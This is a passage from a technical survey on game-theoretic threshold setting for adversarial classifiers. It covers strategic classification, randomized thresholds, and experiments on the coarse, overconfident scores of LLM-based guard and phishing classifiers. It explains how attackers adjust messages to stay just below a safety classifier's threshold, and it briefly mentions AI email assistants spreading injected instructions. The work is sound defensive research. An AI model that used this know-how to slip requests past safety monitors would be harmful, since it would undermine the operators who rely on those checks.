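### Setting a stricter cutoff in advance

If the operator knows how far people can move their scores, it can allow for this when choosing the cutoff. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that the number of books in a home predicts a child's success at school. If a school used this number for admissions, applicants' parents would soon fill their homes with unread books.

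In one model, a designer publishes a classifier, and each person then changes their features if acceptance is worth more to them than the money or effort the change takes. The designer wants decisions to reflect people's original features, so the designer makes the cutoff stricter by the amount people are willing to change.

Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example with scores from 1 to 100, where people are truly qualified at 50 or above. Raising a score costs a third of a unit per point, and acceptance is worth 1 unit. A two-point move is therefore worthwhile, and a three-point move only breaks even, so nobody makes it. With one person at each score, the possible cutoffs compare as follows:

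| Cutoff | Unqualified people accepted | Qualified people rejected | Qualified people who pay | Their total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 48, 49 | none | none | 0 |
| 51 | 49 | none | 50 | 1/3 |
| 52 | none | none | 50, 51 | 1 |
| 53 | none | 50 | 51, 52 | 1 |

With the cutoff at 50, the two unqualified people just below it spend 1 unit between them to get accepted. With the cutoff at 52, they give up and there are no errors, but the qualified people at 50 and 51 now have to spend that unit between them to get accepted.

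The direction reverses for a safety classifier, because senders want low scores. An operator who expects attackers to reduce their scores by 0.1 would lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. Harmless messages that score between 0.4 and 0.5 would then have to be reworded to get through. In the model, honest people know exactly how to reword them because the classifier is public. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops that assumption and has people estimate the classifier from examples. A student with one blocked chemistry question has very few examples, so in practice honest users may be refused instead of just having to make a little extra effort.

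Attackers probably find it easier to change their scores than ordinary users do, since they have more practice and better tools. Suppose that in the example above each point takes them only a sixth of a unit of effort. They will now move up to five points, and the cutoff has to rise to 55 to keep all of them out. Honest people still need a third of a unit per point, so those at 53 and 54 make the effort to get in while those at 50, 51 and 52 give up, and no single cutoff suits both groups. Subsidizing changes for the group that struggles isn't a reliable fix, since *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) shows that this can leave the group worse off.

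With more than one feature, the designer also has to decide what to apply the cutoff to. Hardt and colleagues solve this for what they call separable cost functions, where each set of features has a score and the burden of moving to a higher-scoring set is the difference between the two scores. The designer then loses nothing by putting a single cutoff on that score and ignoring everything else. Features that people can change without any burden drop out of the decision, however well they predicted harm in past data. A spam filter built this way would give little weight to wording that spammers can swap without loss and a lot to the malicious link they need. In a test on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and the assumed cost function was partly wrong.

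The problem is much harder for general cost functions. Hardt and colleagues prove that even a designer who knows everyone's true label can't efficiently get very close to the best possible classifier unless P = NP. Because finding the global optimum is intractable, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) studies local optima, which are classifiers that the designer can't improve by small changes.

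### Noise as a commitment

A stricter cutoff can't screen out unqualified people if they still gain by moving to the top of the scale. In another of Braverman and Garg's examples, half the population has a score of 1 and is unqualified, and the other half has a score of 2 and is qualified. Moving from 1 to 2 lowers a person's payoff by 0.5, and acceptance again raises it by 1. If the designer accepts only people who score 2, the unqualified half moves to 2 and everyone gets in. The only other fixed rules are to accept everybody or nobody, and all three rules are right half the time.

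Now suppose the measurement is noisy, so that people whose true score is 2 always show a 2, but people whose true score is 1 also show a 2 half the time. The designer accepts everyone who shows a 2. Someone at 1 already has a 50% chance of getting in, so moving to 2 would raise that chance by only 0.5, which isn't worth the cost of 0.5. Nobody moves, and the designer is right about all of the qualified people and half of the unqualified ones, for an accuracy of 75%. The less informative measurement produces better decisions because it removes the sharp jump in the chance of acceptance that made moving worthwhile.

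The designer could get the same 75% with exact scores by promising to accept everyone at 2 and a random half of the people at 1. But once people believe the promise and stay where they are, the designer can see exactly who is unqualified and would do better to reject them all. People who expect this will move to 2, and accuracy falls back to 50%. Braverman and Garg prove that, for a single feature and fairly ordinary assumptions about how hard it is to change, any randomized classifier that beats the best fixed one gives its owner this incentive to break the promise. Noisy measurements avoid the problem because the designer can't tell which of the people who show a 2 are unqualified. Two thirds of them are qualified, so accepting them all is still the designer's best choice after people have decided whether to move.

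Noise can also make decisions fairer. Braverman and Garg consider two groups with identical qualifications but moderately different costs of changing their scores. The most accurate single cutoff for the whole population is closer to the one that suits the majority, so it classifies the smaller group less accurately, whether that group's costs are higher or lower. With enough noise, nobody in either group has a reason to change their score, so both groups get the same accuracy.

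Overall accuracy sometimes improves as well, but only slightly in the paper's example. The example has two groups of equal size, and members of one need ten times as much effort as members of the other to raise their score by a point. A classifier that nobody gamed would be more accurate than rejecting everyone. By the paper's formulas, the best sharp cutoff keeps about 88% of that gain, and the noisy version keeps about 91%. Noise always destroys some useful information, so it improves accuracy only when gaming would have destroyed more.

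These results are for one feature and one decision per person, but many online systems let people try again. If the unqualified people in the two-score example could take three independent measurements and needed to score 2 only once, they would pass 87.5% of the time without changing anything, and accuracy would drop from 75% to about 56%.

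## What theory says about randomized thresholds

Suppose the system draws its threshold at random, and the attacker knows the odds but not the result. A strong attack then passes only if the threshold is high, so the attacker must choose between risking a strong attack and settling for a weaker one. Defenders can use game theory to calculate how often the threshold must be low to make attackers choose the weaker attack, and how many false alarms that would cause.

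### The operating-point game

Lisý and colleagues set up a game between a defender and an attacker. The defender picks a threshold between 0 and 1, and the attacker picks an attack intensity on the same scale. The defender catches the attack if its intensity is at or above the threshold. As in the password example, an attack of intensity t earns a reward r(t) if it passes and incurs a penalty p, such as the loss of an IP address, if it fails. An attacker who chooses not to attack earns zero.

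The defender pays an ordinary background cost for false alarms and for missed attacks by people who don't adapt:

b(t) = F(t)·C_FP + (1 − R(t))·C_FN(t)

Here C_FP is the defender's loss from a false positive, and C_FN(t) is the loss from missing an attack of intensity t. If a strategic attack of intensity t passes, the defender loses a further A·C_FN(t), where A is again the number of strategic attackers per non-adaptive attacker.

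The outcome depends on whether the defender moves first. In a Nash equilibrium, both sides choose at the same time, and neither could do better by changing only its own choice. The attacker generally has to randomize too, because a defender who could predict the attack would set the threshold to catch it. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the defender first announces the probability of using each threshold, but not which one it has drawn, and the attacker picks the best reply. This version suits a classifier that attackers can copy and test. Moving first doesn't leave the defender worse off, because it could always announce the probabilities it would have used anyway.

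### How often the threshold has to be low

Let D(t) be the probability that the threshold is at or below t. An attack of intensity t fails with that probability, so on average it earns

(1 − D(t))·r(t) − D(t)·p

The attacker stays away if this is zero or less at every intensity, which means

D(t) ≥ r(t) / (r(t) + p)

To deter an attack whose reward equals the penalty, the defender has to make it fail half the time. If the reward is nine times the penalty, the attack has to fail 90% of the time. To deter attacks with as few false alarms as possible, the defender sets D(t) exactly equal to r(t)/(r(t) + p) up to the threshold with the lowest background cost, and puts the remaining probability on that threshold.

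Lisý and colleagues give an example with r(t) = 1 + t and p = 1. Either kind of error costs 1, and there are two strategic attackers for every non-adaptive one. The false-positive rate is 1 − t. Recall is 100% for thresholds up to 1/2 and then falls linearly to zero. The background cost is therefore 1 − t below 1/2 and t above it, with a minimum of 0.5 at t = 1/2. Any strategic attack that passes costs the defender another 2.

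With any fixed threshold above 0, strategic attackers stay just below it, and the total is at least 2.5. The best fixed threshold is 0, which flags everything and gives a total of 1.

With a random threshold, D(t) = (1 + t)/(2 + t), so D(0) = 1/2 and D(1/2) = 3/5. Half of the probability sits at threshold 0, a tenth is spread between 0 and 1/2 with density 1/(2 + t)², and the remaining two fifths sit at 1/2. The expected cost is

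½·1 + ∫₀^½ (1 − t)/(2 + t)² dt + ⅖·½ ≈ 0.500 + 0.077 + 0.200 ≈ 0.78

That is 22% less than the best fixed threshold. The example also proves that an exact optimum can require infinitely many thresholds, because each additional one reduces the loss slightly. In practice, two thresholds are nearly enough. Using a threshold of 0 with probability 3/5 and 1/2 with probability 2/5 also deters every attack and gives a loss of 0.80, which achieves about 90% of the possible reduction.

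This particular filter is impractical because its average false-positive rate is 78%. The defender also has to keep randomizing the threshold after attackers stay away. At that point it could reduce its loss to 0.5 by leaving the threshold at 1/2, but attackers who expected that would come back. Braverman and Garg found the same temptation in randomized classifiers.

The saving depends heavily on the penalty. Solving the example again for other values of p gives:

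| Penalty | Probability of threshold 0 | Between 0 and 1/2 | Threshold 1/2 | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 4% | 87% | 0.56 |
| 1 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.78 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 3% | 6% | 0.96 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1.00 |

As p falls to zero, r(t)/(r(t) + p) approaches 1 at every intensity, so the defender has to flag everything all the time and randomizing saves nothing.

A defender can also aim for weaker attacks instead of none. Say it uses a low threshold with probability q and a high one otherwise. An attack just under the low threshold always passes and earns r_L. An attack just under the high one earns r_H if it passes, which happens with probability 1 − q. The attacker prefers the weaker attack if

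q ≥ (r_H − r_L) / (r_H + p)

Suppose a successful strong attack earns 10, a weak one earns 4, and a failed attack carries a penalty of 2. The low threshold then has to come up at least half the time to make the strong attack no better than the weak one. With a penalty of 20, 20% is enough, and with no penalty it takes 60%. A random threshold can therefore influence even an attacker who risks no penalty, as long as there is only one attempt, because a failed strong attack forfeits the 4 that the weak one would have earned.

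Unlimited retries without penalty remove that influence too. If the system draws a new threshold for each attempt, the attacker can repeat the strong attack until it passes, which takes two and a half attempts on average when q is 60%. If the system keeps the same threshold, the attacker can search for it as they would for any hidden threshold. Randomization therefore gives little protection against attackers who can retry this way.

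### Results on real ROC curves

Lisý and colleagues computed equilibria for ROC curves from a real network intrusion detector. They set the cost of a false positive to 15 and the attacker's penalty to 2, let rewards go up to about 10, and assumed equal numbers of strategic and non-adaptive attackers. Across 34 curves, the Stackelberg odds reduced the defender's expected cost by an average of 15% (range 5% to 20%) compared with the best fixed threshold, and the Nash odds reduced it by an average of 9% (range 0.5% to 14%). The model computes what a fully informed attacker with these rewards would do, but nobody observed an actual attacker responding to a random threshold.

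In the main example, the defender used the threshold with the lowest background cost 54% of the time and lower thresholds otherwise. The attacker's best response was less than half as intense as the attack just under the best fixed threshold.

This caused many false alarms. One of the lower thresholds had a false-positive rate of almost 80% and was used 13.5% of the time, which alone adds nearly 11 percentage points to the average rate. An operator that limits its average false-positive rate to 1% could use such a threshold at most 1.25% of the time. With a penalty of 2, the formula for q implies that this would persuade an attacker to give up only 0.15 of a reward of 10. The operator could use thresholds with fewer false positives more often, but under a strict false-positive limit it should still expect a much smaller benefit than these averages suggest.

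In a test of a network-scan detector with only two thresholds, raising the penalty also reduced the defender's losses and how often it needed the second threshold. At a penalty of 5, the attacker gave up if the defender used the lowest threshold often enough.

### Dents in the ROC curve

Operators have a reason to randomize thresholds even without attackers. Where an ROC curve has a dent, a threshold in the dent performs worse than a random choice between thresholds on either side of it. The standard fix is to use that random choice instead, which raises recall at the same average false-positive rate. This lets an operator reach the convex hull that Provost and Fawcett recommend.

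The higher recall assumes that attacks stay the same, but Lisý and colleagues point out that strategic attackers will respond differently to the random choice than to the threshold it replaces. Suppose the threshold in the dent lets through attacks worth up to 5, and its neighbors let through attacks worth up to 4 and 20. Against the fixed threshold, attackers send attacks worth 5. If the defender picks one of the two neighbors at random, with equal probability, an attack worth 20 passes half the time. With a penalty of 2 for being caught, it earns 9 on average, so attackers prefer it to an attack worth 4 that always passes. The average value that gets through per attack doubles from 5 to 10.

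With a penalty of 20, the strong attack would earn nothing on average, so attackers would settle for 4 and the coin toss would be an improvement. Since smoothing a dent can help or harm, Lisý and colleagues left the dents in their curves.

### Thresholds on the attacker's reward

In the password game, the score tracks the attacker's gain. With many features, the defender has to decide what to put the threshold on. Dritsoula and colleagues consider every possible classifier and prove that, in equilibrium, the defender loses nothing by using only rules that flag every pattern of behavior whose value to the attacker meets a threshold. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 1,024 patterns and 2¹⁰²⁴ ways to sort them into flagged and passed, but the defender can randomize among at most 1,025 threshold rules.

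The proof relies on both sides caring only about how likely each pattern is to be flagged. A more rewarding pattern can't have a lower chance of detection than a less rewarding one, because attackers would abandon the second and the defender would then stop flagging it. A random threshold on the reward can produce any set of detection chances that rises with the reward.

The defender chooses odds that make the attacker indifferent between attacks. In this model, detected attackers keep their reward but pay a fixed penalty. If the penalty is 10, an attack worth 6 therefore needs a detection chance 20 percentage points higher than one worth 4. A small penalty again gives the defender little influence. If the best attack is worth 10 and the penalty is 2, that attack earns at least 8 even if detection is certain. The defender then randomizes only over attacks worth between 8 and 10, and can't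 make weaker attacks attractive.

The attackers imitate ordinary users. Among the patterns that may or may not be detected, they use each one in proportion to how often ordinary users show it. If they used one more often than that, the defender would do better to flag it every time. A classifier that learns its boundary from past attacks, as logistic regression does, would not necessarily arrive at this rule. In a chatbot, the equivalent score would estimate how much an answer would help an attacker, rather than how closely the request resembles earlier misuse.

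A fixed penalty and a single kind of attacker are strong assumptions. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, drop both. Attackers of type i gain uᵢ(v) if pattern v passes and lose lᵢ(v) if it doesn't. For each type, the defender chooses a number Gᵢ, the most that it will let such attackers earn on average. To hold them to it, the system has to flag v with a probability of at least

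(uᵢ(v) − Gᵢ) / (uᵢ(v) + lᵢ(v))

It uses the largest of these values over all types, or zero if they are all negative. With one type and G = 0, this is the deterrence condition r/(r + p) again. The defender chooses only one number per type, however many features there are, and can estimate these numbers from a labeled sample. To randomize, the defender computes the required probability for a message, draws a number uniformly between 0 and 1, and flags the message if its probability is at least as high as the number.

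Nash and Stackelberg play differ little in this model. Apart from false alarms, the attacker's gains are the defender's losses, so the defender's equilibrium strategy also gives the best worst-case guarantee.

Roussillon and Loiseau illustrate their method with 284,807 card payments. A fraudster gains the amount of a payment that goes through and loses nothing if the bank blocks it, so the probability of flagging a payment reduces to 1 − G/amount. Blocking a genuine payment costs the bank a fixed fraction of the amount. When that fraction was 0.6%, the system flagged about 90% of €700 payments, which implies a G of roughly €70. It would then flag half of €140 payments and none below €70. When the fraction was 7.4%, the system flagged only about 10% of €700 payments. The ordinary payments and the frequency of fraud came from the data, but the fraudsters' choices came from the model.

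Card fraud is a convenient case because the bank knows from the transaction amount what an attack is worth. An AI company would have to estimate this value for each request, and errors in those estimates would make its choice of odds worse.

### Keeping the draw secret

Security games assume that attackers act before they learn which threshold was drawn. If they learned it first, each draw would be a fixed threshold to them. In the worked example, attackers would stay away when the threshold was 0 and attack just below it otherwise, raising the defender's loss from 0.78 to about 1.78, which is worse than with the best fixed threshold.

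Research on learning from strategic applicants reaches the opposite conclusion about secrecy. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, study a system that classifies people one at a time and updates its classifier, while each person alters their features to get accepted. Earlier work had shown that if the random draw stays hidden, the system's excess mistakes over the best fixed classifier can grow in proportion to the number of people. If the system reveals the draw, these excess mistakes can grow more slowly. One reason is that the system can occasionally announce that it will accept everyone, so people have no reason to alter their features and the system can record the true ones. For a safety classifier, this would mean announcing moments when every harmful request gets through, which few operators could accept.

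Even with revealed draws, randomization helps only for a while. Hutton and colleagues consider the case where some classifier in the available family makes no mistakes. Let d be a standard measure of the family's complexity and Δ the largest number of alternatives that anyone can switch to. A deterministic system can be forced into around d·Δ mistakes. A randomized one can keep its mistakes near √(T·d) over T people, up to a logarithmic factor. This advantage runs out when T reaches about d·Δ². With d = 10 and Δ = 100, and ignoring constants and logarithms, a randomized system can keep to about 300 mistakes over the first 10,000 people, while a deterministic one can be forced into about 1,000. After about 100,000 people, randomization has no guaranteed advantage.

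Random thresholds can also make outcomes less arbitrary for people close to a cutoff. With a fixed cutoff, raising a score stops being worthwhile at some point below it, and two nearly identical people on either side of that point get opposite results. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, limit how much similar people's chances of acceptance can differ by capping the density of the threshold distribution. They use a linear program to find the most accurate distribution under the cap. If a score difference of 0.01 may change the chance of acceptance by at most five percentage points, the density can't exceed 5, so the thresholds have to cover a range of at least 0.2. Two similar people can still get opposite results if the system draws a threshold that falls between their scores.

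### Whether randomization can beat every fixed classifier

A related dispute began in image recognition, where attackers change a picture slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. *Randomization matters How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (Pinot, Ettedgui et al., 2020) proves that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better. *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* (Gnecco Heredia, Pydi et al., 2023) proves that for any randomized classifier with two possible outputs, some deterministic one does at least as well. Both theorems are correct because their assumptions about the attacker differ.

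Pinot and colleagues assume that the attacker incurs a penalty for altering a picture. In one version, the penalty is λ for each altered picture, each error is worth 1, and the defender's score is the error rate minus the attacker's penalty. The defender takes a classifier, works out the best attack on it, and builds a second classifier that is optimal against that attack. The defender then uses the first classifier with probability α and the second otherwise.

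With λ = 0.3 and α = 0.8, an attacker who successfully alters a picture against the first classifier alone gains 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. Against the mixture, the same alteration works only 80% of the time, so the expected gain falls to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Some pictures are now vulnerable only through the second classifier, but the attacker leaves them alone because a 20% chance of an error doesn't make up for the 0.3 penalty. The theorem requires α to be larger than both λ and 1 − λ. As λ falls to zero, α has to approach 1, and the mixture becomes the first classifier alone. This is the deterrence condition in another setting, and it fails in the same way when attacks carry no penalty.

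Gnecco Heredia and colleagues let attackers make any change up to a certain size without penalty. Suppose a system flags message x with probability h(x). It could draw a number α uniformly between 0 and 1 and flag x whenever h(x) is above α. An attacker who only wants a harmful message to pass will choose the version within the size limit that has the lowest h. That version is the best choice for every α, so knowing α in advance wouldn't change the attack. The randomized system's error rate under attack is then the average of the error rates for all fixed values of α, so at least one fixed threshold has an error rate no higher than the randomized system's.

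Roussillon and Loiseau use the same procedure, but their attackers choose between attacks of different value. If these attackers know α, they switch to the most valuable attack that passes, and the averaging argument no longer holds. The password game is a counterexample because the random threshold gives a loss of 0.78, while every fixed threshold gives a loss of at least 1.

Whether randomization helps a safety classifier that either flags or passes each message depends on what attackers want and what they lose when they fail. If every version of a request that passes is equally useful to attackers and they lose nothing by failing, some fixed rule is as good as any random one. Randomization can help if attackers have to trade usefulness against the risk of detection and lose something when detected, such as an account that is hard to replace.

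The experiments by Pinot and colleagues don't settle the dispute, because they compared their mixture with a single network that was not the best possible deterministic classifier. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, the mixture kept 55% accuracy under attack, compared with 42% for the single network, which was trained to resist attacks. The mixture was slightly less accurate on unaltered photos, at 80% compared with 83%. The guarantee for deterministic classifiers also doesn't extend to problems with more than two classes, for which Gnecco Heredia and colleagues cite an example where a randomized classifier beats every deterministic one.

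Mixing can still improve on a limited set of classifiers when an attacker can fool each of them but not all with the same change. In one of Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' examples, every straight-line classifier has an error rate of at least 1/3 under attack, but an even mixture of two of them has an error rate of 1/4. Mixing thresholds on a single score can't help in this way, because a message that passes the strictest threshold passes all the others. Any benefit must come from the attacker's trade-off between reward and risk.

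The deterministic rule that matches a mixture is usually a weighted vote, so the system has to run every classifier on each message instead of picking one. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) describes a general way to build such a rule by fixing a number of random draws in advance and taking the majority decision. With enough draws, the vote performs nearly as well under attack as the original randomized classifier, and it always gives the same answer to the same input.

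The weights and cutoff for the vote need to be chosen carefully. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) constructs two classifiers whose simple average is easier to attack than either one alone. Choosing between them at random is at least as robust as using the weaker one.

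## Experiments on coarse and extreme classifier scores

The games above let a defender put the threshold anywhere, but many current classifiers offer few useful places for one. A language model used as a classifier normally writes a verdict, such as "safe" or "unsafe", so the operator has to get a score another way. One method, which *TWGuard* (2026) describes for Meta's Llama Guard, is to use the probability the model assigned to the verdict's first token. Another is to ask the model to state a probability. In experiments, token probabilities often cluster near 0 and 1, and stated probabilities take only a handful of values.

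### Three classifiers on the same email

Bista and colleagues compared three models on 39,935 public emails. They trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, on about two thirds of the emails. They also prompted Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, without training them on the emails, to output the probability that an email was phishing. BERT gave 1,176 different scores, while Claude gave 11 and GPT-4o gave 10. Claude never gave a score between 0.3 and 0.7.

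The target was a false-positive rate of at most 1%. Three of the four methods for setting the threshold used a validation set with 1,705 legitimate emails. One used the raw scores, another used scores adjusted by temperature scaling, and the third used scores adjusted by isotonic regression. The fourth method, conformal calibration, used a separate set of 2,000 legitimate emails.

Temperature scaling converts a score to log-odds, divides by a constant T, and converts the result back. With T = 2, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.67, 0.9 becomes 0.75, and 0.95 becomes 0.81. The threshold moves along with the scores, and tied emails stay tied. Isotonic regression fits a rising staircase to labeled examples, which can merge neighboring scores but can't split a tied group. For both Claude and GPT-4o, all three methods therefore ended up with the same boundary and the same results on the test emails:

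| Model | Recall, raw threshold | False-positive rate | Recall, conformal | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 99.6% | 0.8% | 99.5% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 93.8% | 4.0% | 87.5% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | 88.7% | 1.5% | 56.4% | 0.1% |

Keeping false alarms within the limit lowered Claude's recall by 6 points and GPT-4o's by 32. GPT-4o produced only a tenth of the false alarms allowed, because the next lower threshold would have exceeded the limit. Bista and colleagues would reject GPT-4o for this job.

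Claude's 4.0% is too far above the target to be due to chance. A threshold with a true rate of 4% should flag about 68 of the 1,705 validation emails, and the limit allowed 17. The code may have used the score at the 99th percentile as the threshold and flagged everything at or above it, including all the emails tied at that score. If so, counting the flagged validation emails would have revealed the problem, and conformal calibration deserves less credit for the improvement.

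Changing the target shows how unevenly the language models respond. These are the recalls with conformal calibration:

| Target false-positive rate | BERT | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 96.8% | 4.0% | 56.4% |
| 0.5% | 99.2% | 72.9% | 56.4% |
| 1% | 99.5% | 87.5% | 56.4% |
| 5% | 99.9% | 87.5% | 88.7% |
| 10% | 100% | 97.0% | 95.3% |

Raising the limit from 0.1% to 0.5% increases Claude's recall from 4% to 73%, but raising it from 1% to 5% does not change recall. For GPT-4o, raising the limit from 0.1% to 1% does not change recall either.

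Breaking ties at random raised GPT-4o's recall to 80.0% at the 1% false-positive target, with an average false-positive rate of 1.1%. But the random tie-break could decide the outcome for 17.2% of the emails, and repeated runs disagreed on 7.0%. Claude's recall rose by less than one percentage point.

In a separate experiment, Bista and colleagues ran GPT-4o at a nonzero temperature, so its answers varied between runs. With one answer per email, it produced 33 different scores and had a recall of 28.5% under conformal calibration. Averaging three answers per email produced 105 different scores and raised recall to 73.2%, while the false-positive rate stayed at about 0.5%. More distinct scores are evidently not enough to raise recall, since the varying single-answer version had three times as many as the deterministic version but half the recall. Random variation probably gives some legitimate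 emails very high scores, and averaging reduces that. Averaging also triples the number of calls to the model.

Only BERT had trained on these emails, so coarse scores alone don't explain the gap between it and the other two models. The test is also easier than a real inbox. About 71% of the unwanted emails were ordinary spam rather than phishing, and a simple classifier could tell which collection an email came from 97.7% of the time. Both prompted models, GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025), are now old.

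### What a conformal guarantee covers

The rank that Bista and colleagues give each email is a conformal p-value. If k of n known legitimate emails score at least as high as the new one, the p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

With n = 2,000 and a limit of 1%, the system flags an email if k is at most 19, because 20/2,001 is just under 1%. The guarantee holds because a new legitimate email, if it comes from the same source as the 2,000, is equally likely to take any of the 2,001 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of landing in the top 20 is 20/2,001. Ties count against flagging, so if 30 calibration emails score 0.9 or higher, every new email at 0.9 has a p-value of about 1.5% and passes.

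A p-value of 1% doesn't mean that the email has a 1% chance of being legitimate. The guarantee limits false alarms but not missed detections, so GPT-4o could meet it while missing almost half of the unwanted mail. It also applies to legitimate email as a whole, so the false-alarm rate could be much higher for one group of senders than for another.

The 1% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn. When Bista and colleagues repeatedly calibrated BERT on random sets of 100 emails, the false-positive rate averaged 0.6% with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, so the rate from a single set could easily exceed the limit. With 1,000 emails, the standard deviation was 0.2 points.

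The guarantee fails if new legitimate messages differ from the calibration set. BERT had a false-positive rate of 2.1% when calibrated on legitimate email from the company Enron and tested on legitimate email from another collection, SpamAssassin. GPT-4o had a rate of 1.7% when calibrated on SpamAssassin and tested on Enron.

Xiao found a much larger failure with a similar rule, using a classifier that looks for copied malicious instructions. Xiao set a threshold that flagged none of 192 legitimate replies from each of two AI email assistants. On 192 new replies from each, written for different request templates and source formats, it flagged 15 from one assistant and 69 (36%) from the other. The stricter threshold also caught only 1 of the 19 replies that did spread instructions, compared with 11 at the default of 0.5.

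Attackers who disguise their emails don't affect the guarantee, because it concerns only legitimate mail. They could reduce recall to zero while the false-positive rate stayed at the operator's target. But attackers who got their own high-scoring messages into the calibration set could raise the threshold.

### How written reasoning pushes scores to the extremes

Chegini and colleagues studied a different problem, in which scores take many values but cluster at the ends of the scale. They ran each model with and without written reasoning before the verdict. In both cases, the score was the probability of the verdict "Unsafe" relative to "Safe". The safety model they trained to reason in writing was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

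Reasoning raised its average accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6% at the default threshold. Under a limit on false positives, it did much worse:

| False-positive limit | Recall without reasoning | Recall with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 19.8% | 3.7% |
| 1% | 40.0% | 13.8% |
| 3% | 54.8% | 32.2% |
| 5% | 62.6% | 46.0% |

Reasoning raised accuracy but ranked messages worse on average, with an AUROC of 0.855 compared with 0.884 without it. On OpenAI's moderation benchmark, accuracy rose from 67% to 81% while the AUROC fell from 0.950 to 0.921. A threshold of 0.5 apparently suited the reasoning mode better, and some of the accuracy gap would probably close if each mode had its own threshold.

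With reasoning, most scores fell below 0.1 or above 0.9. Without it, more of them fell between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong verdicts tended to have less extreme scores. To see how this happened, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token and measured the score. For one harmless prompt, the score started at 0.09 and ended at 0.99. The average score of false positives also climbed steadily as the reasoning went on. Some of this climb is expected, because false positives are harmless messages that ended above 0.5, but that doesn't explain why their scores ended close to 1.

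Extreme scores do no damage if they keep messages in the right order. The damage comes from harmless messages that score as high as harmful ones. The reasoning model's default false-positive rate was 15.3%, so to get down to 1% the operator has to give up about 93% of the false alarms. If the scores of flagged messages carried no information at all, the operator would have to give up 93% of the correct flags too, cutting recall from 76.9% to about 5%. The actual figure of 13.8% suggests that the scores retained only a little useful ordering. (The calculation is rough because the rates are averages over nine benchmarks.)

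The size of the effect varied widely between models. In QwQ-32B, a model built to reason, reasoning lowered average safety recall at the 1% limit from 31.7% to 8.1%. In Qwen2.5-14B, a general model that the researchers prompted to reason, it lowered recall only from 32.6% to 30.4%.

Reasoning helped in some cases. On the safety benchmark Aegis, K2-Think, another reasoning model, had a recall of 40.9% with reasoning and 28.4% without it. The largest gains came in tests of whether an answer is faithful to its source documents. On one of these, CovidQA, QwQ-32B caught 70.6% of unfaithful answers with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Its false-positive rate with reasoning was only 2.4% at the default threshold, so meeting the 1% limit reduced recall much less.

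Asking the model to state its confidence worked even worse than reading token probabilities. When QwQ-32B gave its confidence as a number from 0 to 100 without reasoning, its recall at the 1% limit was zero on five of the nine safety benchmarks. On XSTest, which has many harmless prompts that sound dangerous, recall was 94.9% with token probabilities and 0% with stated confidence. The two kinds of score ranked messages in broadly similar orders, so Chegini and colleagues attribute the gap to the coarseness of the stated numbers. Reasoning raised average recall with stated confidence from 10.0% to 15.5%, but in the same test it lowered recall with token probabilities from 30.6% to 16.8%.

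Chegini and colleagues recommend running both modes and averaging their scores. On CovidQA, this raised QwQ-32B's recall to 79.2%, higher than either mode alone. The results on safety benchmarks were weaker. Compared with running without reasoning, averaging raised Qwen2.5-7B's recall from 33.5% to 34.3% but lowered Qwen2.5-32B's from 36.1% to 33.0%. Averaging was slightly more accurate than either mode for both models, but it requires two runs.

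A simpler remedy is to tell the model to answer "unsafe" only if it is at least 90% certain. With reasoning, this raised QwQ-32B's recall on the ToxicChat benchmark from 21.5% to 40.1%, though the model still did better overall without reasoning.

### Newer guards

Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and QwQ-32B are old models now, but later tests have found the same pattern. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) examined GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a guard for text and images that writes about 238 tokens of reasoning per verdict. Almost all of its scores (99.8%) were at zero or one. At a false-positive limit of 1%, it kept only about a tenth of its recall.

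Rounding may have contributed to this. Na used a 16-bit number format that has no values between about 0.996 and 1. If the software also stored the verdict probabilities in that format, it would have rounded both 0.999 and 0.99999 to 1. An operator could then recover the difference by saving log-odds instead. But if the model was equally certain about its right and wrong verdicts, a more precise format wouldn't help.

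The reasoning seldom affected the verdict. When Na had the guard write new reasoning for the same input, the verdict changed in 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, writes no reasoning. It was slightly more accurate than GuardReasoner at judging whether responses were harmful, and took 68 milliseconds instead of 10 seconds. Its scores were also well calibrated, differing from how often it was right by an average of 4.3 percentage points, or 1.5 after temperature scaling. Temperature scaling can improve calibration, but it doesn't change which messages rank highest. Good calibration doesn't guarantee high recall at a 1% limit, and Na doesn't report ResponseGuard's recall at that limit. The study therefore shows that one reasoning guard fails there, but not that ResponseGuard succeeds.

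Removing the reasoning doesn't always fix overconfidence. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, measured an average calibration gap of 13.8 points for Qwen3Guard, which predicts a verdict directly. They argue that the usual training method causes this because it grades the model on a single verdict token. The model can then rely on any feature that separates the safe and unsafe training examples, and ignore the rest of the text. In one of their examples, several guards became highly confident that a prompt was unsafe as soon as they reached the words "credit card details", whatever the context.

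Their alternative, LLaDA-Guard, hides parts of the message and measures how well a model can fill them in, first assuming the message is unsafe and then assuming it is safe. The score is the difference between the two log-likelihoods. If these likelihoods were exact, a threshold on this score would give the highest possible recall at any false-positive rate, but they are estimates from a trained model. The calibration gap fell to 8.8 points, which is still large.

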